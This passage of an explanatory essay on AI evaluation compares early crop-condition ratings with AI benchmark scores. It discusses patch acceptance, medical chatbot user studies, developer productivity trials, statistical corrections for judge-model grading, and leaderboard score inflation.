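If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted rate is 34 / 68, or 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that had passed the tests. Test scores averaged 24 points above the adjusted acceptance rates and 35 points above the unadjusted ones.

The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject sound AI patches as often as sound human ones. The 68% also has a standard error of about seven points, which METR's margins of error don't include. If the true figure were 80%, the adjusted rate in the example would be 42.5% instead of 50%. But the gap exists with or without the adjustment.

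Some of the rejected patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others passed the tests but broke something else or didn't fix the problem. METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of better work, because each had only one attempt, while human developers usually revise their code after feedback.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that tests taken from real projects can reject a valid fix because developers wrote them to check a different one. METR looked for such cases by showing maintainers patches that had failed the tests, and found a valid patch for only one of 27 problems.

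The gap between test and use can be much larger when the user is not an expert. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine having the symptoms described in a written scenario. Participants named the conditions that might be relevant and chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Doctors had decided the right answers beforehand. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use either one of three chatbots or whatever they would use at home, usually a search engine or a trusted website.

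When the chatbots received the full scenario directly, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same chatbots named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time. People without a chatbot chose the right course of action about as often as those with one, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

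The transcripts help to show why accuracy fell. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, 26 points below their score alone. One reason is that users left out symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with an incomplete description. Accuracy fell by at least another 34 points after the chatbots had mentioned a relevant condition. They suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of their suggestions were correct. Users were not very good at picking out the correct ones, since 39% of the conditions they listed were correct.

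The chatbots were 2024 models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+), and the participants weren't ill or frightened. Newer models may be better at asking about missing symptoms, but a higher medical exam score wouldn't show whether they are, because exam questions already include the relevant symptoms.

### Can users judge the effect themselves?

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) compared developers' impressions of how AI affected their speed with the time their tasks took. Sixteen developers did 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A random draw decided whether they could use AI for each task.

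| | Time for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast before the study | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | 119 minutes |

The developers thought AI had saved them a fifth of their time, but it had slowed them down. The size of the slowdown is uncertain (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), but even a 2% slowdown is far from the 20% saving they reported. Doing the work had barely changed their opinion. Each developer did a task only once, with AI or without it, and so never saw how long it would have taken the other way, whereas a crop reporter at least hears about the harvest.

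AI tools have improved a great deal since then, and people's estimates of them have risen. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked about the value of their work, the median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times as much, depending on the wording. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher who builds a data dashboard in an hour instead of a week has worked much faster, but may not have needed the dashboard.

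METR asked about value in several ways, and the answers were moderately consistent, but consistent answers can still be wrong. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. They may have been more realistic because they knew about the earlier trial, or have overreacted to it. The sample also wasn't representative, as only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

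METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, to measure how much AI now speeds developers up. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the data are unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed did not submit tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks for which AI was not allowed.

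Suppose AI cuts the time a developer spends by 40% on half of their tasks and saves nothing on the other half, so the average saving is 20%. If the developer leaves out of the trial half of the tasks that AI speeds up, the measured saving will be 13%. The missing tasks make AI look worse, whereas a flooded field that drops out of the crop ratings makes the remaining corn look better.

METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the time per task by 18% among the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial (with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by 4% among the 47 new developers (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase). METR thinks the true benefit is probably larger. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) estimated an overall speed-up of 20%, instead of 6%, using assumptions about the missing tasks and developers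 that were chosen to favour a large effect. Even that is far less than working three times as fast, although the survey took place some months later and covered different people.

Trials of other tools face the same difficulty. As people depend more on a tool, it becomes harder to find anyone who will do the same work without it, so estimates of its effect become less certain as the tool becomes more important.

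### Is the order right?

METR's review of patches gives some reason to doubt that the better AI system gets the higher test score. A buyer choosing between two systems may care only about that ranking, not whether both scores are too high. GPT-5 had 61 patches that passed the tests and Claude Opus 4 had 60, but maintainers found GPT-5's code substantially weaker in quality than that of Anthropic's models. Opus 4 had nine more passing patches than its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, yet maintainers accepted hardly any more of its work. Many of the additional patches worked but were too badly written to accept.

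The order of the chatbots in the medical study depended on what the researchers counted.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot mentions one in conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Relevant conditions in the user's final answer, on average (95% interval) | 0.42–0.54 | 0.39–0.50 | 0.34–0.43 |

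Command R+ was the worst of the three on its own and the best in conversation, but its users gave the weakest answers. Most of these differences are small enough to be due to chance, and three systems are too few to test a ranking. Even if the order had been the same in the first and last rows, chance alone would produce that match one time in six.

Bean and colleagues also examined whether tests without users can at least identify the medical problems that people will handle badly when using a chatbot. They gave the chatbots 236 questions about the same conditions, taken from MedQA, a widely used set of medical exam questions. The chatbots' exam scores were largely unrelated to how well people did when using them. In several cases, a chatbot scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%.

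The researchers then replaced the participants with an AI model that played the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, more often than real people did. They were also much too uniform, choosing the right course of action either every time or never in 26 of the 30 combinations of chatbot and scenario. When simulated patients did 30 points better on one scenario than on another, real people using the same chatbot did only about 6 to 10 points better at choosing a course of action and no better at naming conditions. Unlike the exam, the simulation included a conversation, but it left out most of the mistakes real people make.

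Expert ratings of research ideas had a similar problem. In an earlier study, experts scored ideas by AI higher than ideas by human researchers. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers each carry out a randomly assigned idea. People wrote 19 of the ideas, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 24. Each researcher spent 103 hours on average and wrote a short paper. Reviewers then scored the finished projects from 1 to 10 without knowing where the ideas came from.

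| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every measure before the work and lower on every measure after it. Their scores fell significantly more, but it is less certain that the human ideas ended up better. The difference in final scores is significant on every measure except novelty if each of the 181 reviews counts as separate evidence, but on none if each idea counts once. Counting each idea once is safer because the four or five reviews of a project aren't independent.

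An idea's score before the work was also only weakly correlated with its score afterward. The AI ideas that had seemed most exciting even tended to get lower excitement scores afterward. Noise must explain part of the weak correlation. If half of the variation in each set of scores were noise, a perfect relationship between an idea's promise and its result would appear as a correlation of only 0.5. But noise in individual scores would not make the average effectiveness score for AI ideas fall by almost two points while the average for human ideas stayed about the same.

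The reviewers' comments suggest a better explanation. Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that a method would work and judged how interesting it would be if it did. Afterwards they could see, for instance, that one AI idea was not clearly better than a simple instruction to show empathy. Early crop ratings run high for a similar reason, because a field that is healthy in May can still be damaged by drought. The comparison is limited, because the human ideas could also have failed when tested, yet they kept most of their scores.

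The researchers who carried out AI ideas spent less time on them (94 hours compared with 113), but reviewers found the two groups of projects equally faithful to the original ideas and their code equally good. In six of the AI projects, the researchers used an automatic evaluation instead of the planned study with human participants, which may have made the results less interesting. Leaving those six out didn't change the conclusion. All the ideas were about prompting language models, so the result may not apply to other kinds of research or to newer models.

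### When two judgements disagree

In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number. Hong had work by both models graded by hand against the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%.

Models that tie on an index can still have large differences on particular kinds of work. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down the index for an earlier pair of models. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed by 164 to 167 on software engineering. Someone choosing a model to write software would have done better to use the software engineering score than the overall one.

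Chance may also account for some of the 17 points. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the October version of Epoch's test had 11 tasks. If the November test was about as long, and the gap between the two models typically varied by 25 points from task to task, the average gap would have a standard error of 7.5 points. A 17-point gap would then probably be real but not precisely measured.

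The hand graders looked at realistic work and applied a standard that Epoch really uses, but their grades are a second judgement rather than an outcome, so they don't prove the index wrong. Other careful testers reached a different verdict. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology, although it calls the model bad at software engineering. The two tests may measure different work. A harvest eventually shows which crop rating was closer, but neither test result shows which model would be more useful to a particular firm.

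The Remote Labor Index has the same limitation, because no client had to pay for the AI systems' work. According to the Center for AI Safety, the index's evaluators accepted 15.8% of the freelance projects that Claude Fable 5 completed, about twice the figure for Opus 4.8.

Epoch has one small result from actual use. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from their test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. An employer's decision to use the output is much better evidence than another grade. Dropping the task also makes the test harder. If the other 11 tasks average 65% and the chart task would have scored 95%, leaving it out lowers the average from 67.5% to 65%.

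### Does the score still hold for new systems?

Experts' forecasts of effectiveness were too high by an average of 0.05 points for human research ideas and 1.9 points for AI ideas. If the experts had tested their scores only on the human ideas, they would have had good reason to trust the scores, and a correction based on that test would have left nearly all of the error for AI ideas in place. Similarly, success with corn was no guide to the cotton ratings.

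The same thing can happen from one AI model to the next. In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 were close together on Epoch's index and tied at 65% in the hand grading, so the two measures seemed to agree. A month later, their successors tied on the index but were 17 points apart in the hand grading. The judge model for the Remote Labor Index also proved too lenient once it graded newer models.

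METR found signs that the gap between test scores and maintainers' acceptance rates was growing. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than adjusted acceptance rates. If this continued, a correction of 24 points would be about ten points too small after a year. METR acknowledges that the evidence for this trend is weak. The standard error is 5.5 points, and if the comparison includes only models that were the best available at release, the difference falls to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, acceptance rose faster than test scores. Five models are also too few to predict the gap for the next one.

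Another way to test a score is to check whether people achieve more after switching to a higher-scoring model. On 12 June 2026 a US export-control order cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for about two and a half weeks, and most developers using it in Anthropic's coding tool went back to Opus 4.8. Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-generated article, summarizes a study in which Yining Hua of Harvard examined the interruption. Projects accepted the developers' code at nearly the same rate as before. Five model upgrades earlier in the year also had no reliable effect on that rate, but starting to use a coding agent made a large difference.

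The interruption is useful evidence because the developers didn't choose it. Normally the keenest developers switch to a new model first, and they might have got more done even without it. But two and a half weeks is a short time, and some of the code accepted in that period may have been written earlier.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports contrary evidence. Participants spent eight hours speeding up an AI training script with either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Everyone did the same task with AI, so the design avoided the missing tasks that spoiled the second trial. METR measured success by timing the script, so nobody had to grade the work. However, this was a pilot with a single task, and it compared two AI models rather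 than AI with no AI.

Both results could be right. The outcomes differ, and so do the comparisons, since Opus 4.8 is newer than Opus 4.6. Making one script faster depends mainly on the person and the model, while getting code accepted also depends on the reviewer. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found a bottleneck in review in data from 718 firms. They compared firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times and found that the tools made coding more productive, but the gains didn't fully carry over into finished software. After firms adopted AI agents, reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of the code needed revision.

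A score may measure a model accurately and still poorly predict what a firm will produce with it. Similarly, wheat ratings can predict the harvest without changing the price of wheat. An evaluator has to decide in advance whether the score should predict if the code works, if maintainers accept it, or if the firm ships more software.

None of these studies tracks whether benchmark scores predict a company's revenue or a patient's health. Measuring even more immediate results is expensive. The 43 researchers who carried out ideas for Si and colleagues worked a total of about 4,400 hours. At $20 an hour, plus $600 for each finished project and $50 for each review, the study cost roughly $123,000 before computing costs. It produced 43 outcomes for a model that has long since been replaced.

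## How can ratings be corrected when few outcomes are known?

An evaluator who can obtain only a few outcomes can use them to correct many easily collected ratings. Crop forecasters use past seasons to estimate how far early ratings usually fall, then lower the new rating by that amount. AI evaluators can have experts grade a small sample of answers, measure how far a judge model's verdicts differ from the experts' grades, and adjust the judge's score for all the answers.

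### Lowering an early crop rating

farmdoc daily describes two ways to turn a June rating into a yield forecast. A forecaster can fit a separate formula for each week of the season, which automatically allows for that week's usual optimism. But early ratings are so weakly related to the harvest that such a formula is unreliable. The other way uses a single formula, fitted to final ratings and yields, where the relationship is strongest. The forecaster then has to estimate the final rating:

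expected final rating = current rating − average past fall between this week and the end of the season

yield forecast = 0.7134 × expected final rating + 123.67

The correction shrinks during the season. For corn, it reaches zero by mid-August. In mid-September, it raises the rating by almost three points, because ratings then tend to be slightly below their final level. For soybeans, it is about nine points in mid-June and reaches zero by early September.

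In late May 2017, reporters rated 65% of the corn good or excellent, and the correction lowered this to 57%. The harvest set a record of 176.6 bushels per acre (USDA NASS, *Crop Production 2017 Summary*, 2018). The table includes the August forecast (USDA NASS, 2017) for comparison.

| Forecast of the 2017 corn yield | Bushels per acre | Too low by |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, corrected to 57% | 164.3 | 12.3 |
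| First rating, uncorrected (65%) | 170.0 | 6.6 |
| Final rating (66%) | 170.8 | 5.8 |
| USDA's August forecast | 169.5 | 7.1 |

The correction nearly doubled the error. It assumed that the rating would fall by eight points, but the rating rose by one. That mistake accounts for about half of the 12.3-bushel error, and a forecaster who knew the final rating would still have missed by the other half. Farm and Dairy reports that a lack of extreme heat helped to raise the yield, and nobody could have known in May that the heat would stay away.

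One bad result is weak evidence against the correction, because a correction that is right on average can be too large in most years. From 1999 to 2016, the corn share fell by less than eight points in 12 of the 18 seasons, but fell by 52 points in the 2012 drought. The average fall of 7.6 points is also uncertain, with a standard error of about three points. The 2017 result still shows that a May forecast needs a wide margin of error, and farmdoc daily had advised treating its figure with "considerable caution".

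### Should a high rating be lowered more?

A fixed correction takes the same number of points off every rating. Irwin and Hubbs (2018), in *Does the Bias in Early Season Crop Condition Ratings ... Vary with the Magnitude of the Ratings?*, examined whether high early ratings fall further than low ones. They divided the seasons from 1986 to 2017 into thirds by their first rating.

| Seasons, by first rating | Corn: first | Corn: final | Soybeans: first | Soybeans: final |
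|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest third | 76.6% | 64.1% | 70.7% | 60.5% |
| Middle third | 68.6% | 64.7% | 65.0% | 55.8% |
| Lowest third | 57.5% | 59.0% | 55.1% | 52.8% |

The corn seasons with the highest first ratings started 19 points above those with the lowest but finished only five points above them. Correcting every first rating by the same amount would have left the full 19-point gap in the forecasts. Irwin and Hubbs explain that the weather is seldom excellent for an entire season. Statisticians call this pattern regression to the mean. An unusually high rating is usually due partly to luck, which may not last. For the same reason, if a company picks an AI system because it scored highest of 50 on one test, that system will probably do somewhat worse on new questions.

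The size of the extra correction for a high rating is much harder to estimate. Each third contains only 10 or 11 seasons, and without 2012 the average fall in the highest third of corn seasons shrinks from 12.5 points to 8.1. When Irwin and Hubbs sorted the seasons by their mid-June ratings instead, the corn pattern largely disappeared, with average falls of 5.0, 5.4 and 3.5 points in the highest, middle and lowest thirds. By then the 2012 rating had dropped from 77% to 63%, which moved that season from the highest third to the lowest. The soybean pattern was clearer in the mid-June sort, with falls of 10.7, 5.7 and 1.4 points.

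In June 2018, when reporters rated 79% of the corn and 73% of the soybeans good or excellent, Irwin and Hubbs suggested a decline of 5 to 10 points for both crops. This range uses such limited evidence sensibly because it allows for a fall without implying that its exact size is known.

### Testing a correction only on later years

A correction that depended on how high the rating was would have done better in 2017. In the six corn seasons with the lowest first ratings between 1999 and 2016, ratings fell by an average of 2.8 points. Lowering 65% by that much gives a forecast of 168.0 bushels, which is 8.6 too low instead of 12.3. But Irwin and Hubbs published their analysis in 2018, when they already knew how 2017 had ended, so this improvement is weak evidence of how the correction would do in a new season.

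Testing a correction on the same seasons used to calculate it is even less informative. Subtracting the average fall from every first rating makes the average error in those seasons exactly zero, whether or not ratings fall in future seasons.

A fair test goes through the seasons in order and uses only what a forecaster would have known at the time. Such a test is possible because Irwin and Hubbs list every season's first and last rating. For each year from 2004 to 2017, the corrected forecast in the table below is that year's first corn rating minus the average drop from first to last rating in the seasons from 1999 through the previous year.

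| Forecast of the final corn rating, 2004–2017 | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 7.4 points | 9.4 points |
| Root mean squared error | 14.8 points | 14.2 points |
| Seasons in which it was closer | 9 | 5 |

The corrected forecast has the smaller squared error only because it reduced the 2012 error from 52 points to 46. The drought then raised the correction for 2013 to nine points, but the rating fell by only one point that year. Even this test slightly favours the correction, because nobody picked 1999 as the starting year until much later. In the contest between forecasting methods, which covered more seasons and used percentage errors in yields, a similar correction reduced the typical error in early June from 8.8% to 7.6%. The case for using the correction therefore depends partly on how much a forecaster cares about rare, very large errors.

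Judge models need the same kind of test. If a company tries 20 prompts and keeps the one that agrees best with 200 expert grades, some of that agreement is luck. The company needs new expert grades to find out how good the judge is.

### Correcting a pass rate by the judge's error rates

Suppose a judge model passes 60% of a system's answers. Experts check a sample and find that the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones. If half of the answers are correct, then out of every 100 the judge accepts 45 of the 50 correct ones and 15 of the 50 wrong ones, which makes 60. The true rate is therefore 50%. In general,

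true rate = (pass rate + share of wrong answers rejected − 1) / (share of correct answers accepted + share of wrong answers rejected − 1)

For this judge, that is (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.60 = 50%.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to judge models in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* and point out that an uncorrected score can be too high or too low. With the error rates in the example, the judge overrates any system that is right less than 75% of the time and underrates any that is right more often, so a weak system and a strong one look more alike than they are.

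The corrected figure also needs a margin of error, because the error rates come from a limited number of expert labels. Writing p for the pass rate, t for the true rate, a for the share of correct answers accepted and r for the share of wrong answers rejected,

variance = [p(1 − p) / answers judged + (1 − t)² × r(1 − r) / wrong answers labelled + t² × a(1 − a) / correct answers labelled] / (a + r − 1)²

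The 95% interval extends about 1.96 times the square root of this variance on each side of the estimate. Lee and colleagues also make small adjustments for small samples. If the judge has graded 10,000 answers and experts have labelled 100 correct answers and 100 wrong ones, the result is 50%, give or take 9.1 points.

The correction is fragile because it divides by a + r − 1. This number, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts wrong answers as often as correct ones. An error of one point in the pass rate becomes an error of 1.7 points in the corrected figure when J is 0.6, and of 10 points when J is 0.1.

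Lee and colleagues tested the correction in simulations with the same error rates as in the example, 1,000 judged answers and 200 labels. Intervals based on the uncorrected score almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. They also tested the correction on Chatbot Arena data, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and the human votes as the truth. Using a tenth of the votes to measure the judge's errors brought the average bias close to zero for all six models tested, but the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to distinguish models of similar quality.

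The same method works for scales with more than two grades, but it needs many more labels. A pass/fail judge has two error rates to estimate, while a judge using six grades has 30, because it can mistake each grade for any of the other five. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that avoided extreme grades when rating 1,000 conference papers. It gave "weak accept" to 312 papers on average, though only 250 deserved it. Correcting with 200 labels brought the average down to 265, but made the count vary about five times as much from one simulation to the next.

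### Combining a few expert labels with many verdicts

If experts have labelled a random sample of 200 answers and found half of them correct, the evaluator can estimate the system's accuracy at 50% without using the judge. The margin of error is 6.9 points, smaller than the 9.1 points of the error-rate correction. The correction uses the labels only to measure the judge's mistakes, not as direct evidence of the system's accuracy.

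Lee and colleagues worked out how accurate a judge model must be for their correction to be more precise than the labels alone. A judge that is equally good at recognising correct and wrong answers must be right at least 85% of the time, even in the most favourable case, where half of the answers are correct. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

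Prediction-powered inference makes better use of the labels. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientists who have many machine predictions and few measurements. For a pass rate, the formula is

corrected rate = judge's pass rate on the unlabelled answers − (judge's pass rate on the labelled answers − experts' pass rate on the labelled answers)

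If the judge passes 60% of both groups and the experts pass 50% of the labelled answers, the corrected pass rate is 60 − (60 − 50) = 50%. The crop correction likewise subtracts the average past error from the new rating. But AI evaluators have an important advantage because they can have experts label a random sample of the answers being scored. A crop forecaster in May has no outcomes from the current season and must rely on earlier ones.

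The 95% interval is

corrected rate ± 1.96 × √(variance of the judge's errors / labelled answers + variance of the judge's verdicts / unlabelled answers)

When the judge has graded thousands of answers, the second term is tiny, and the width depends mostly on how much the judge's errors vary. The formula completely subtracts a constant error, such as a judge always scoring ten points too high.

A later version, known as PPI++, adds a weight, λ, which controls how much the judge counts:

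corrected rate = experts' pass rate + λ × (judge's pass rate on the unlabelled answers − judge's pass rate on the labelled answers)

With λ = 1 this is the original method, and with λ = 0 it does not use the judge. The labels show which value gives the narrowest interval, so λ is near zero for a useless judge. In the example, the best value is 0.61. The table compares the methods for 200 labelled and 10,000 unlabelled answers.

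| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 60% | ±1.0 points |
| Expert labels alone | 50% | ±6.9 points |
| Error-rate correction | 50% | ±9.1 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 50% | ±6.1 points |
| PPI++ | 50% | ±5.5 points |

Using the judge alone gives by far the smallest margin and the only wrong answer. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that with large samples, prediction-powered inference is always more precise than the error-rate correction. It also proves that for pass/fail verdicts, no standard method can beat PPI++ when the labelled answers are a random sample.

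The gain from this judge is still modest. Its 10,000 verdicts make the 200 labels as informative as about 316, and more verdicts could not raise that above 320. If the judge were right 95% of the time on both correct and wrong answers, the same 200 labels would be as informative as about 1,050. Improving a mediocre judge is therefore much more useful than running it on more answers.

### Labels have to come from the cases being scored

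Suppose a second system passes 66% of the time with the same judge, an apparent lead of six points over the first. Its wrong answers are more persuasive, so the judge rejects only 60% of them instead of 70%. Its true rate is

(0.66 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.26 / 0.50 = 52%

Most of the lead disappears. But an evaluator who saved money by reusing the first system's error rates would get 0.36 / 0.60 = 60%. That correction would be worse than none, because it would increase the lead from six points to ten.

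*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case in which this kind of error reversed a comparison. Two judge models graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a test with known answers. Gemma scored 4.8 points higher when graded against the known answers.

| Estimated lead of Gemma over Qwen, in points | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
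|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Error-rate correction, same rates for both systems | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Error-rate correction, separate rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +13.7 |

Using the same error rates for both systems put Gemma far behind, with intervals that excluded zero. The judges were much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's, and Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Measuring the rates separately removed the false certainty but gave intervals more than 95 points wide. PPI++ put the right system ahead but exaggerated its lead. The true value was just outside its interval with Mistral Large as the judge and just inside it with Gemma 4 31B. The two results may share an unlucky sample of labelled questions, so they are not independent evidence against the method.

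Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each system before sharing labels. A clear difference is a reason not to share, but the lack of one doesn't prove that sharing is safe. On maths questions, the two systems were almost equal, and the check found no significant difference in J. The shared correction still put Gemma 5.7 or 8.9 points behind, depending on the judge, and the intervals again excluded zero.

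Prediction-powered inference can also go wrong if the labels come from a different test. Suppose the 200 labelled answers come from an easier test, on which the first system is right 75% of the time. The judge also passes 75% of them, because its two kinds of error happen to cancel. The average error is therefore zero, and the method leaves the first system's score at 60%. The error-rate correction would still give 50%, because the judge's error rates are the same on both tests. Lee and colleagues prefer the error-rate correction for this reason, particularly when an evaluator has an old set of labels and the share of correct answers keeps changing.

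A random sample from each system's own answers avoids both problems, and it should include answers the judge rejected as well as those it accepted. In the first example, experts who checked only accepted answers would find 75% of them correct and might conclude that the system's true rate is 0.75 × 60%, or 45%. They would miss the five correct answers in every 100 that the judge had rejected.

If some kinds of answer matter more or are harder to judge, the evaluator can label extra cases of those kinds, as long as the calculation weights each kind by its real share of all answers. The experts should grade without seeing the judge's verdict, so that it can't influence theirs.

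Correcting a judge model's ratings of a new system requires new labels for that system. The judge model for the Remote Labor Index had almost no average error on the older models, so subtracting that error would not have corrected its leniency towards GPT-5.5.

### How many labels are enough?

The number of labels needed depends on the method, the quality of the judge and the size of the difference that matters. For the first system in the example, an evaluator who wants a margin of error of five points needs about 380 labels without a judge, 640 with the error-rate correction and 240 with PPI++. The last two figures assume an unlimited number of judged answers.

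Lee and colleagues give a much lower figure, about 200 labels, for an interval less than ten points wide with a judge that has the same error rates. That figure assumes a pass rate of 30%, which this judge would give a system whose answers were all wrong. A true rate can't be below zero, so the formula cuts off the lower part of the interval. This makes the interval narrower, so 200 is not a good general rule.

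Comparisons between similar systems need far more labels. In the example, using PPI++ with 200 labels per system gives the two-point lead a margin of error of about eight points. Reducing that margin to two points would take roughly 3,200 labels per system. Having experts label both systems' answers to the same questions could lower that number, because some questions are hard for both systems and part of the noise cancels. If the evaluator can't get enough labels, they should report that the comparison is inconclusive.

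Choosing how many correct and wrong answers to label helps a little. The judge makes more mistakes on wrong answers, so labelling those improves the error-rate correction more. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten of each first to see where the judge errs, then dividing the rest accordingly. With 200 labels in the example, the best split is about 121 wrong answers and 79 correct ones, but it makes the interval only 2% narrower than an even split does.

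### What if the experts disagree?

All these methods assume the experts' labels are correct. If experts mislabel 10% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, a system that is right 30% of the time will get a corrected score of about 34%. Labeling more answers would narrow the interval around 34%, making the wrong figure look more certain. Having several experts label each answer reduces this problem if their mistakes are mostly independent.

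But experts may also disagree because more than one label is reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual way of collecting labels, which forces raters to choose one, hides this. Suppose people are asked whether a comment is toxic. 20% think only "yes" is reasonable, 40% think only "no" is, and the other 40% would accept either. If everyone in the last group picks "no" when forced to choose, 20% of people will answer "yes". A judge model with the same split that picks "yes" when either answer is acceptable will answer "yes" 60% of the time. The people and the model seem to disagree strongly, although they differ only in which answer they pick when both are acceptable.

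Guerdan and colleagues therefore suggest asking raters to mark every label they consider reasonable. Across 11 rating tasks and nine judge models, judges chosen by their agreement with forced choices performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen by their agreement with these fuller answers. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, an earlier version of the paper, gives an example in which models graded the fluency of summaries. One common measure of agreement favoured GPT-3.5 Turbo, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet best estimated how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo instead added 28 percentage points to the error in that estimate.

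These results depend partly on assumptions about how often people would have accepted a second label, because the existing data contained only their forced choices. The researchers tried a range of values based on the judge models, which they could ask for either one label or every label they would accept. On fluency, the chance that a judge answering "not fluent" would also accept "fluent" ranged from about 10% to 53% across judges. People may differ less from one another, in which case forced choices would do less harm.

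The simplest remedy is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters exactly when to use it. If an evaluator already has a large set of forced choices, Guerdan and colleagues recommend asking raters to label a small part both ways. In their experiments, 100 such pairs were enough to choose judges almost as well as with full answers for every case.

The evaluator also has to decide what share of people must accept a label for it to count. In the example, 60% of people consider "toxic" a reasonable label for the comment, so a website that removes toxic comments should remove this one if its threshold is half, but not if it is two-thirds. The judge's error rates depend on this threshold, so an evaluator who changes it has to recalculate them, even if the judge and the labels stay the same.

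## Where does the comparison between crops and AI systems fail?

A crop's rating doesn't affect how it grows, but AI developers use their systems' ratings to decide what to train and release. A rating that tracks quality well at first can therefore stop tracking it once developers aim for a high score, a problem researchers call Goodhart's law. AI evaluation also differs because some properties of AI systems never produce an outcome to check a rating against, nobody has good figures for what people use AI for, and developers often grade their own products.

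### Developers can select and train for a score

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied two million votes on Arena, covering 243 models from 42 developers. It found that some developers could test many unreleased versions of a model at once and publish only the score of the version they chose. Meta tested 27 versions in one month shortly before it released Llama 4.

Publishing only the highest of several scores inflates it even when all the versions are equally good, because the highest score probably benefited from luck:

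expected inflation = typical error of one score × k

Here k is the average highest value in a set of draws from a standard bell curve. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten and 2.00 for 27.

The researchers tested this by entering one model twice without telling Arena the entries were identical. The entries scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a 95% margin of error of about 21 points, so its typical error was about 11. With errors of that size, publishing the better of two identical entries raises the score by six points on average, and publishing the best of 27 raises it by about 22.

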